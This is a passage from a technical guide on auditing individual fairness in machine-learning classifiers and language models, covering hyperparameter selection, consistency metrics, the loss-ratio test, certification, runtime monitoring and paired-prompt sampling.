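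Among the remaining settings, the developer picks the most consistent one above the accuracy floor. With a floor one point below ordinary training, this rule selects λ = 500 on the census data and λ = 5 on COMPAS. Copying λ from a paper is risky because the selected value can differ this much between datasets, even with the same method and floor.

The same plot can compare two methods. *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models* calls one method better than another if it is fairer at every level of accuracy. If the curves cross, the better method depends on the floor. For SenSR, the developer varies the budget instead of λ. In Yurochkin and Sun's simulation, varying the budget gave no intermediate options, because even a budget of zero produced the fully horizontal boundary.

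A single accuracy figure is not enough for the final decision, since opposite changes can cancel out. A classifier that recognises 80% of toxic and 80% of harmless comments has the same balanced accuracy as one that recognises 74% and 86%. In Garg and colleagues' experiment, the classifier caught fewer toxic comments while its AUC stayed the same. The developer should report missed toxic comments and wrongly flagged harmless ones separately for each group, and set a limit on both. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* notes that a sweep often reveals settings that improve both group and individual fairness, and these are easy to overlook without figures for each group.

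The sweep should use validation data, with the test data kept for the chosen model. Choosing the best of many models on the test data would make both accuracy and consistency look better than they are. Yurochkin and Sun selected their settings on a separate split and fixed them before running the ten repetitions they report.

If people can change their own records, the developer should keep clean accuracy somewhat above the floor. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* simulates applicants who learn that similar people get similar decisions and copy accepted neighbours. Accuracy typically fell by 2% to 4% when training had not allowed for such copying. This loss cannot be measured on clean test data.

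## Checking whether the training worked

When the pairing penalty falls during training, the model is treating the two inputs in each training pair more alike. This is only weak evidence about how it treats other people or other alterations. An auditor has to test new pairs, search for bad cases and, where the network is small enough, try to prove that there are none. It makes sense to start with the check that takes the least work, since a model that fails it needs no further testing.

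### Gaps and consistency on prepared pairs

The auditor runs the model on test examples and their counterparts, then computes the average output gap and the prediction consistency.

A small average gap can hide a serious failure. An average of 0.01 over 100 comments may mean that every score moved by 0.01, or that 99 stayed the same and one went from 0 (certainly harmless) to 1 (certainly toxic), so the auditor should also report the largest gap. Consistency measures only whether scores cross the decision threshold, so a change from 0.49 to 0.51 counts as a reversal but one from 0.51 to 0.99 does not. It also falls quickly as the number of counterparts grows. If every swap independently has a 1% chance of reversing a decision, consistency is 99% with one counterpart and 61% with 49.

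A model that gives everyone the same output passes both checks perfectly, and ordinary accuracy may not reveal the problem. In *Correct-By-Construction*, a verification program proved the census network fair for every input before training, when the network was 75.4% accurate. About 76% of the people in that dataset earn less than $50,000, so predicting a low income for everyone would be about as accurate. A constant classifier has a balanced accuracy of 50%, so every fairness figure should be reported with balanced accuracy or the error rate for each class.

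A model's predictions can also be consistent but wrong. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbation Effects on Robustness and Individual Fairness*, tested four language-model classifiers on biographies, online comments, film reviews and census records written out as text. They reworded both members of each pair, without changing the meaning, to find wordings that would make both predictions wrong. The predictions stayed consistent in 93.9% of cases but were correct in only 71.3%.

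An auditor can measure how often a model is right on both versions of an input by counting the pairs with two correct predictions. Separate figures for accuracy and consistency give only a range. If a two-class model is right on 90% of the originals and consistent on 95% of the pairs, it could be right on both versions for between 85% and 90% of the pairs.

### Alterations the model has not trained on

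Good results on the training swaps may not carry over to new ones. Garg and colleagues found this with held-out group terms, and Yurochkin and colleagues found it with hand-picked names. A developer should set aside some terms or names before training to test on later, and should also test at least one kind of change that is not on any list.

Li and colleagues tested one such alteration, rewording, by replacing words with synonyms chosen separately for each member of a pair. In 18.0% of cases, they found wordings that kept the prediction for the original correct but made the prediction for the counterpart wrong. They found such wordings in 7.9% of cases when both members had to receive the same synonyms.

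The higher figure can reflect sensitivity to wording as well as bias, because the two texts now differ in both their wording and the group they mention. A model that mishandles an unusual synonym would fail this test even if its output did not depend on the group. Testing all four combinations of wording and group would separate the two effects.

The synonyms must also preserve the meaning. A filter based on how close two words are in a model's internal representation would let "Guangzhou" replace "China", because the words are related. Li and colleagues used a language model trained to judge implication, and required the original and reworded texts to imply each other. Another language model rated how well the reworded texts preserved the meaning, giving them 4.6 out of 5 with this filter and 3.4 with the closeness filter.

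### The loss-ratio test

Alterations prepared in advance test only the changes that someone thought to include. *Statistical inference for individual fairness* (Maity, Xue and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that instead searches for alterations that make the model perform worse, then uses the results in a statistical test. The auditor needs a fair metric, access to the model's gradients and a labelled sample of people who were not in the training data.

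For each person, a program runs a search like SenSR's for a set number of steps, then divides the loss on the altered record by the loss on the original. A ratio of 1 means the search did not increase the loss. For the loan applicant in the earlier example, the loss rose from 0.13 to 1.37, a ratio of more than 10.

With S as the average ratio over n people and V as its standard deviation, the test statistic is

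T = S − 1.645 × V/√n

If T exceeds a tolerance, the auditor rejects the claim that the model is fair. Subtracting the second term allows for chance. In large samples, the factor 1.645 keeps the probability of rejecting a model that meets the tolerance at about 5% or less.

Suppose an audit of 100 people finds a ratio of 1.1 for 80 of them and 4 for the other 20. The average is 1.68 and the standard deviation is 1.17, so T = 1.68 − 1.645 × 1.17/10 = 1.49. This exceeds a tolerance of 1.25, so the model fails. If the audit had covered only 20 people in the same proportions, T would be 1.24 and the model would pass, so a pass can mean that the sample was too small.

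Maity and colleagues take the tolerance of 1.25 from the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines, under which the selection rate for any group should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The tolerance is the reciprocal of four-fifths, so it allows the loss to rise by up to a quarter. This is an analogy rather than a legal standard, because the rule compares selection rates between groups, not losses.

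The ratio can also be misleading in individual cases. If the probability of the correct label falls from 99.9% to 99.0%, the loss rises tenfold although the decision doesn't change. If it falls from 51% to 45%, the decision flips, but the ratio is only 1.19. Very small losses make the ratios vary more, which makes real unfairness harder to detect.

A second version of the test avoids this by dividing the error rate after the search by the error rate before it. However, this ratio penalizes accurate models more. If the search raises a model's error rate from 1% to 2%, the ratio is 2. A model whose error rate rises from 20% to 24% has a ratio of only 1.2, even though the search caused it to make four times as many new mistakes as the first model.

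Maity and colleagues applied both versions to census-income classifiers that had no access to race or gender. The "Reductions" method in the next table trains for group fairness. The figures summarise ten repetitions.

| Training | Balanced accuracy | T, from losses | Runs rejected | T, from errors | Runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.7% | 3.68 | 100% | 2.26 | 100% |
| Sensitive directions removed beforehand | 82.5% | 1.66 | 90% | 1.80 | 80% |
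| Reductions | 80.0% | 5.71 | 100% | 3.28 | 100% |
| SenSR | 76.5% | 1.02 | 0% | 1.08 | 0% |

The ordinary classifier failed the test every time, so leaving out the race and gender columns did not make it individually fair. SenSR passed every time, though its balanced accuracy was about five points lower. But the auditors built their fair metric the same way as SenSR's, using test data instead of training data. The result therefore shows that SenSR achieved what it was trained for, but not whether the metric describes similarity correctly. In a simulation, Maity and colleagues rotated the metric's sensitive direction by 5 and 10 degrees, and the test began to reject some fair models that relied heavily on the legitimate feature.

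Stopping the search early can let an unfair model pass, though it cannot make a fair one fail more than 5% of the time. On the census data, the test detected the unfair classifiers only after enough steps. Maity and colleagues used 500 steps and recommend searching for as long as the computing budget permits.

### When a search finds nothing

A long search for failures can still miss them, as image-recognition researchers found with adversarial logit pairing. Kannan and colleagues reported that their model correctly classified 27.9% of photographs from the large ImageNet collection under attack, compared with 1.5% for the best earlier defence. Their own run of ordinary adversarial training, which trains on attacked images without a pairing penalty, reached 3.9%.

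Engstrom and colleagues tested a model that Kannan and colleagues had released and ran the attack for longer. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the model gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer 98.6% of the time. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but said that their 27.9% figure came from other, unreleased models. The result therefore shows that the released model was not robust, but it does not directly test the original claim.

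Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) repeated the exercise with several models and datasets in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. They varied the search settings and started from many points. The table compares accuracy under a standard search and under their strongest one.

| Training | Images | Standard search | Strongest search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial logit pairing, released model | Tiny ImageNet | 31.8% | 3.6% |
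| Clean logit pairing | Handwritten digits | 62.4% | 4.1% |
| Adversarial training | Small photographs | 18.6% | 7.3% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | Small photographs | 23.6% | 10.7% |

Clean logit pairing, another method from Kannan and colleagues, penalises logit differences between randomly chosen images, which usually show different things. Counterfactual logit pairing is a different method with the same abbreviation, CLP.

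The searches failed because the penalty had changed how the loss varies around each image, which made the model's mistakes harder to find but did not remove them. After paired training, the loss could have many small peaks near an image, and the search stopped on one of them before reaching the higher loss at which the model makes a mistake.

On the small photographs, adversarial logit pairing kept part of its advantage over adversarial training, leading by 3.4 points even under the strongest search. Mosbach and colleagues could not say whether this lead was real or would disappear under a still stronger search.

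Fairness audits face the same risk, because the true worst case may be worse than the one a search finds. The risk is greatest for methods such as SenSR and SenSeI, which train with much the same search as the audit uses. A model could learn to make that search fail without becoming fair. The image studies do not show that this happens with these methods, and changes confined mainly to a few sensitive directions leave fewer ways for it to happen than changes to every pixel. Still, a loss ratio near 1 is weak evidence of fairness if it comes from a single search. The search used by Maity and colleagues always starts from the original record and follows a fixed rule, so two auditors can get the same answer, but both could also miss the same failure.

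An auditor can repeat the search with more steps, other step sizes and several starting points, and check that the worst result stops getting worse. Trying random permitted alterations, which do not depend on the gradient, also helps. When the permitted alterations form a short list, such as 50 group terms, the auditor can run all of them instead of searching and get an exact answer for that list.

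### Proving that no large gap exists

Certification works from the other side, by proving a ceiling that no permitted alteration can exceed. Benussi and colleagues look for the largest output difference between any two similar people:

δ_max = max |f(x′) − f(x″)| over all x′ and x″ with d(x′, x″) ≤ ε

Here f is the network's output and d is the fair metric. The certificate doesn't require either person to be in the data, unlike the training method, in which one member of each pair is always a training example.

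The solver uses an approximation that can overstate the true maximum gap but never understate it. As it runs, it finds larger gaps and lowers its upper bound on the maximum. The auditor can stop it at any time, and the latest upper bound is still a valid guarantee. Benussi and colleagues usually stopped it after three minutes.

On the census data, they trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 units and certified it at ε = 0.2. With SenSR the ceiling was 0.042, so no two people within that distance can receive probabilities more than 4.2 percentage points apart. Their own training method lowered the ceiling to 0.0007 but took nine hours. The SenSR result is somewhat reassuring because it shows that, at least for this network, SenSR didn't seem fair merely because a search had missed unfair treatment.

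Networks whose only fairness measure was removing the sensitive columns did much worse. At ε = 0.25, their upper bounds exceeded 0.5, so the certificate could no longer guarantee that two similar people would fall on the same side of a 50% threshold.

Even with a low ceiling on the difference between similar people's predicted probabilities, two people with probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 can receive different decisions if the cutoff is 0.5. The guarantee also depends on how well the metric measures similarity between people.

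Network size is the main practical limit on certification. Most of the certified networks had one to four layers of 8 to 64 units. Benussi and colleagues also obtained usable ceilings for networks with two layers of up to 2,048 units, but the ceilings rose with size. They attribute the rise mostly to the solver running out of time, so a high ceiling on a large network may reflect the solver's limits more than the network's unfairness. In the worst case, the solver's running time grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

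A stricter, yes-or-no form of certification tests whether changing a sensitive attribute can ever change the decision, but it often gives no useful answer for trained models. *Correct-By-Construction* reports that the verification program Fairify examined 25 commonly used classifiers, found violations in 19, reached no verdict on 6 and proved none of them fair. Fairify divides the input space into parts and checks each one. It finished all 16,000 parts for the untrained census network in 38 minutes, but only 21 parts for a trained network in almost three hours.

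### Certificates for larger networks

Guaranteeing that a model is fair to every conceivable person takes effort on people who will never apply. Wicker, Piratla and Weller, in *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* (2023), give the example of a three-year-old billionaire who wants a small business loan. They instead certify the model's fairness for the people in a dataset and for any population that is not too different from them.

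For each person, the method encloses all permitted alterations in a box, with a lowest and a highest value for every feature, and carries these ranges through the network. If feature a lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and feature b between 0.4 and 0.6, a unit that computes 2a − b must lie between 1.2 and 1.8. The output range bounds how far the person's score can move. This takes about as much computation as two ordinary predictions.

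The method gains speed by giving up precision. Suppose that two units both compute 2a − b and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always zero, but if we know only each unit's range, it could be anywhere from −0.6 to 0.6. This imprecision builds up from layer to layer, so the upper bounds become looser as networks grow.

To cover other populations, the method lets each person's box grow, limits the average growth, and finds the division of that growth that gives the highest average ceiling. The average gap is guaranteed to stay below that highest average if the population shifts by no more than the limit. Like SenSR's budget, this guarantee allows some individuals to fare much worse than the average.

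Wicker and colleagues trained networks with two layers of 256 units to predict income from US census data. For three of the networks, they added one of the new ceilings, or an estimate of it, to the training objective. The table shows the average ceiling for the people in the test data and the ceiling that also covers shifted populations.

| Training | Accuracy | Ceiling, test data | Ceiling, shifted populations |
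|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive column removed | 82.0% | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| SenSR | 78.2% | 0.895 | 0.995 |
| Ceiling for each training example | 77.1% | 0.076 | 0.130 |
| Estimate for shifted populations | 76.3% | 0.035 | 0.095 |
| Ceiling for shifted populations | 72.5% | 0.002 | 0.042 |

A ceiling near 1 guarantees almost nothing, since probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. SenSR's network may still be fair, but this method could not prove it. A network usually has to be trained for a certificate to get a good one, and here the strictest version of that training lowered accuracy by 9.5 points.

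The method is much faster than the exact solver. Wicker and colleagues trained networks with up to 4,096 hidden units in under an hour on a laptop. They say earlier methods were limited to a few dozen units. Benussi and colleagues certified larger networks than that, but could only train networks closer to that size. A network with 4,096 units is still far smaller than a modern language model.

*Correct-By-Construction* starts training from a provably fair network and aims to make certifying the finished model unnecessary. In a test on law-school records, changing the recorded gender left the prediction unchanged for all test examples, compared with 25.6% after ordinary training and 90.4% with the strictest method from Wicker and colleagues. Accuracy was practically the same as with ordinary training. The method's proof is weaker than a certificate for one finished network because it holds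 only on average over the randomness in training. The proof also covers only changes to the sensitive attribute itself, not discrimination through other columns.

### Watching decisions after release

Certification methods cannot handle large commercial models, and an outside auditor may not have access to the models' gradients. In *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025) monitor a model's decisions while it is in use. Their program, Clemont, stores every input with its output. For each new decision, it searches for earlier inputs that are within a set distance of the new one but received a different result, and shows them to a human reviewer.

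An alarm proves that the model does not treat all similar inputs alike under the chosen metric and thresholds. A lack of alarms doesn't prove that the model is fair, because the people who would reveal the unfairness may not have applied yet. For example, a lender that has never had two similar applicants from different groups will see no alarms about group membership, however biased its model is. The developer can fill this gap by also running the model on a counterpart of each application and logging both results.

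The monitor uses only inputs and outputs, so the size of the model does not slow it down. Gupta and colleagues used it with image models of more than 350 million parameters and inputs of about 150,000 numbers, and each check took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds. The work grows with the number of stored decisions, since a simple monitor compares each new input with all earlier ones. Data structures that group nearby inputs can reduce the number of comparisons. The tests included a run of 10.5 million decisions. Storing every decision also requires keeping personal records for a long time, which may conflict with privacy rules.

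### Side effects on group fairness

None of these checks measures whether error rates or decision rates are equal across groups. Paired training can move them in either direction.

Suppose a lender's model approves half of the applicants in each of two groups. Members of the second group have better financial records on average, but the model lowers their scores because of their names. Training on name swaps removes that disadvantage, and the second group's approval rate rises to 65%. The model now treats individuals more fairly, but the two groups' approval rates are no longer equal. If the second group's records had been worse on average, the same correction could have brought unequal rates closer together.

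SenSR improved group fairness in the income experiment by Maity and colleagues. They measured how often the model correctly predicted a high income and how often it wrongly did so, then averaged the differences between men and women in these two rates. SenSR reduced this average from 15.1 to 7.4 points, and the corresponding racial difference fell from 6.1 to 4.8. Reductions, which trains for group fairness, almost eliminated the gender difference but raised the loss ratio from 3.68 to 5.71. Maity and colleagues suspect that it balances the groups by treating similar people from different groups differently. Benussi and colleagues also found that both their method and SenSR improved group fairness compared with removing the sensitive columns.

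In other experiments, paired training increased the differences between groups. It widened the largest gap between the sexes in Jung and colleagues' tests on photographs, and Garg and colleagues' strongest penalty made toxic-comment detection less equal across groups.

When the auditor compares each group's error rates before and after paired training, small changes can be due to chance if the rates are based on few cases. If the test data contain only 50 toxic comments about a group and the model catches 80% of them, the margin of error is about 11 points in either direction, so a change of three points would be little evidence that the training had an effect.

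### Paired prompts for generative models

A classifier normally gives the same score each time it receives the same input. A language model usually picks each word at random according to its probabilities, so it can give different answers to the same prompt. If an auditor asks once about a male applicant and once about a female one, they cannot tell whether a difference between the answers comes from bias or from this randomness.

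Suppose that a model recommends approving a loan 70% of the time, whatever the applicant's gender. Two independent answers will disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. An auditor who asked once per prompt would see 42% of the decisions change when the gender changed, although gender had no effect. Asking the same prompt twice would produce the same rate of disagreement, so the auditor needs that rate as a baseline.

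Repeating each prompt gives a better estimate of the difference. If the model approves 14 of 20 requests for the man and 12 of 20 for the woman, the difference is ten percentage points, with a margin of error of about 29 points. With 140 and 120 approvals out of 200 each, the margin shrinks to about nine points, slightly less than the difference. More answers to the same pair of prompts don't show how the model treats other pairs, so to learn about the model in general, the auditor should average the differences over many pairs.

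Making the model always choose the most likely word removes most of the randomness, but it can exaggerate small differences between paired inputs and hide large ones. Approval probabilities of 51% and 49% become a yes and a no, while 99% and 51% both become a yes. For yes-or-no questions, if the developer provides the probability of each answer, the auditor can compare the probabilities for the two inputs directly, as with a classifier, without sampling.
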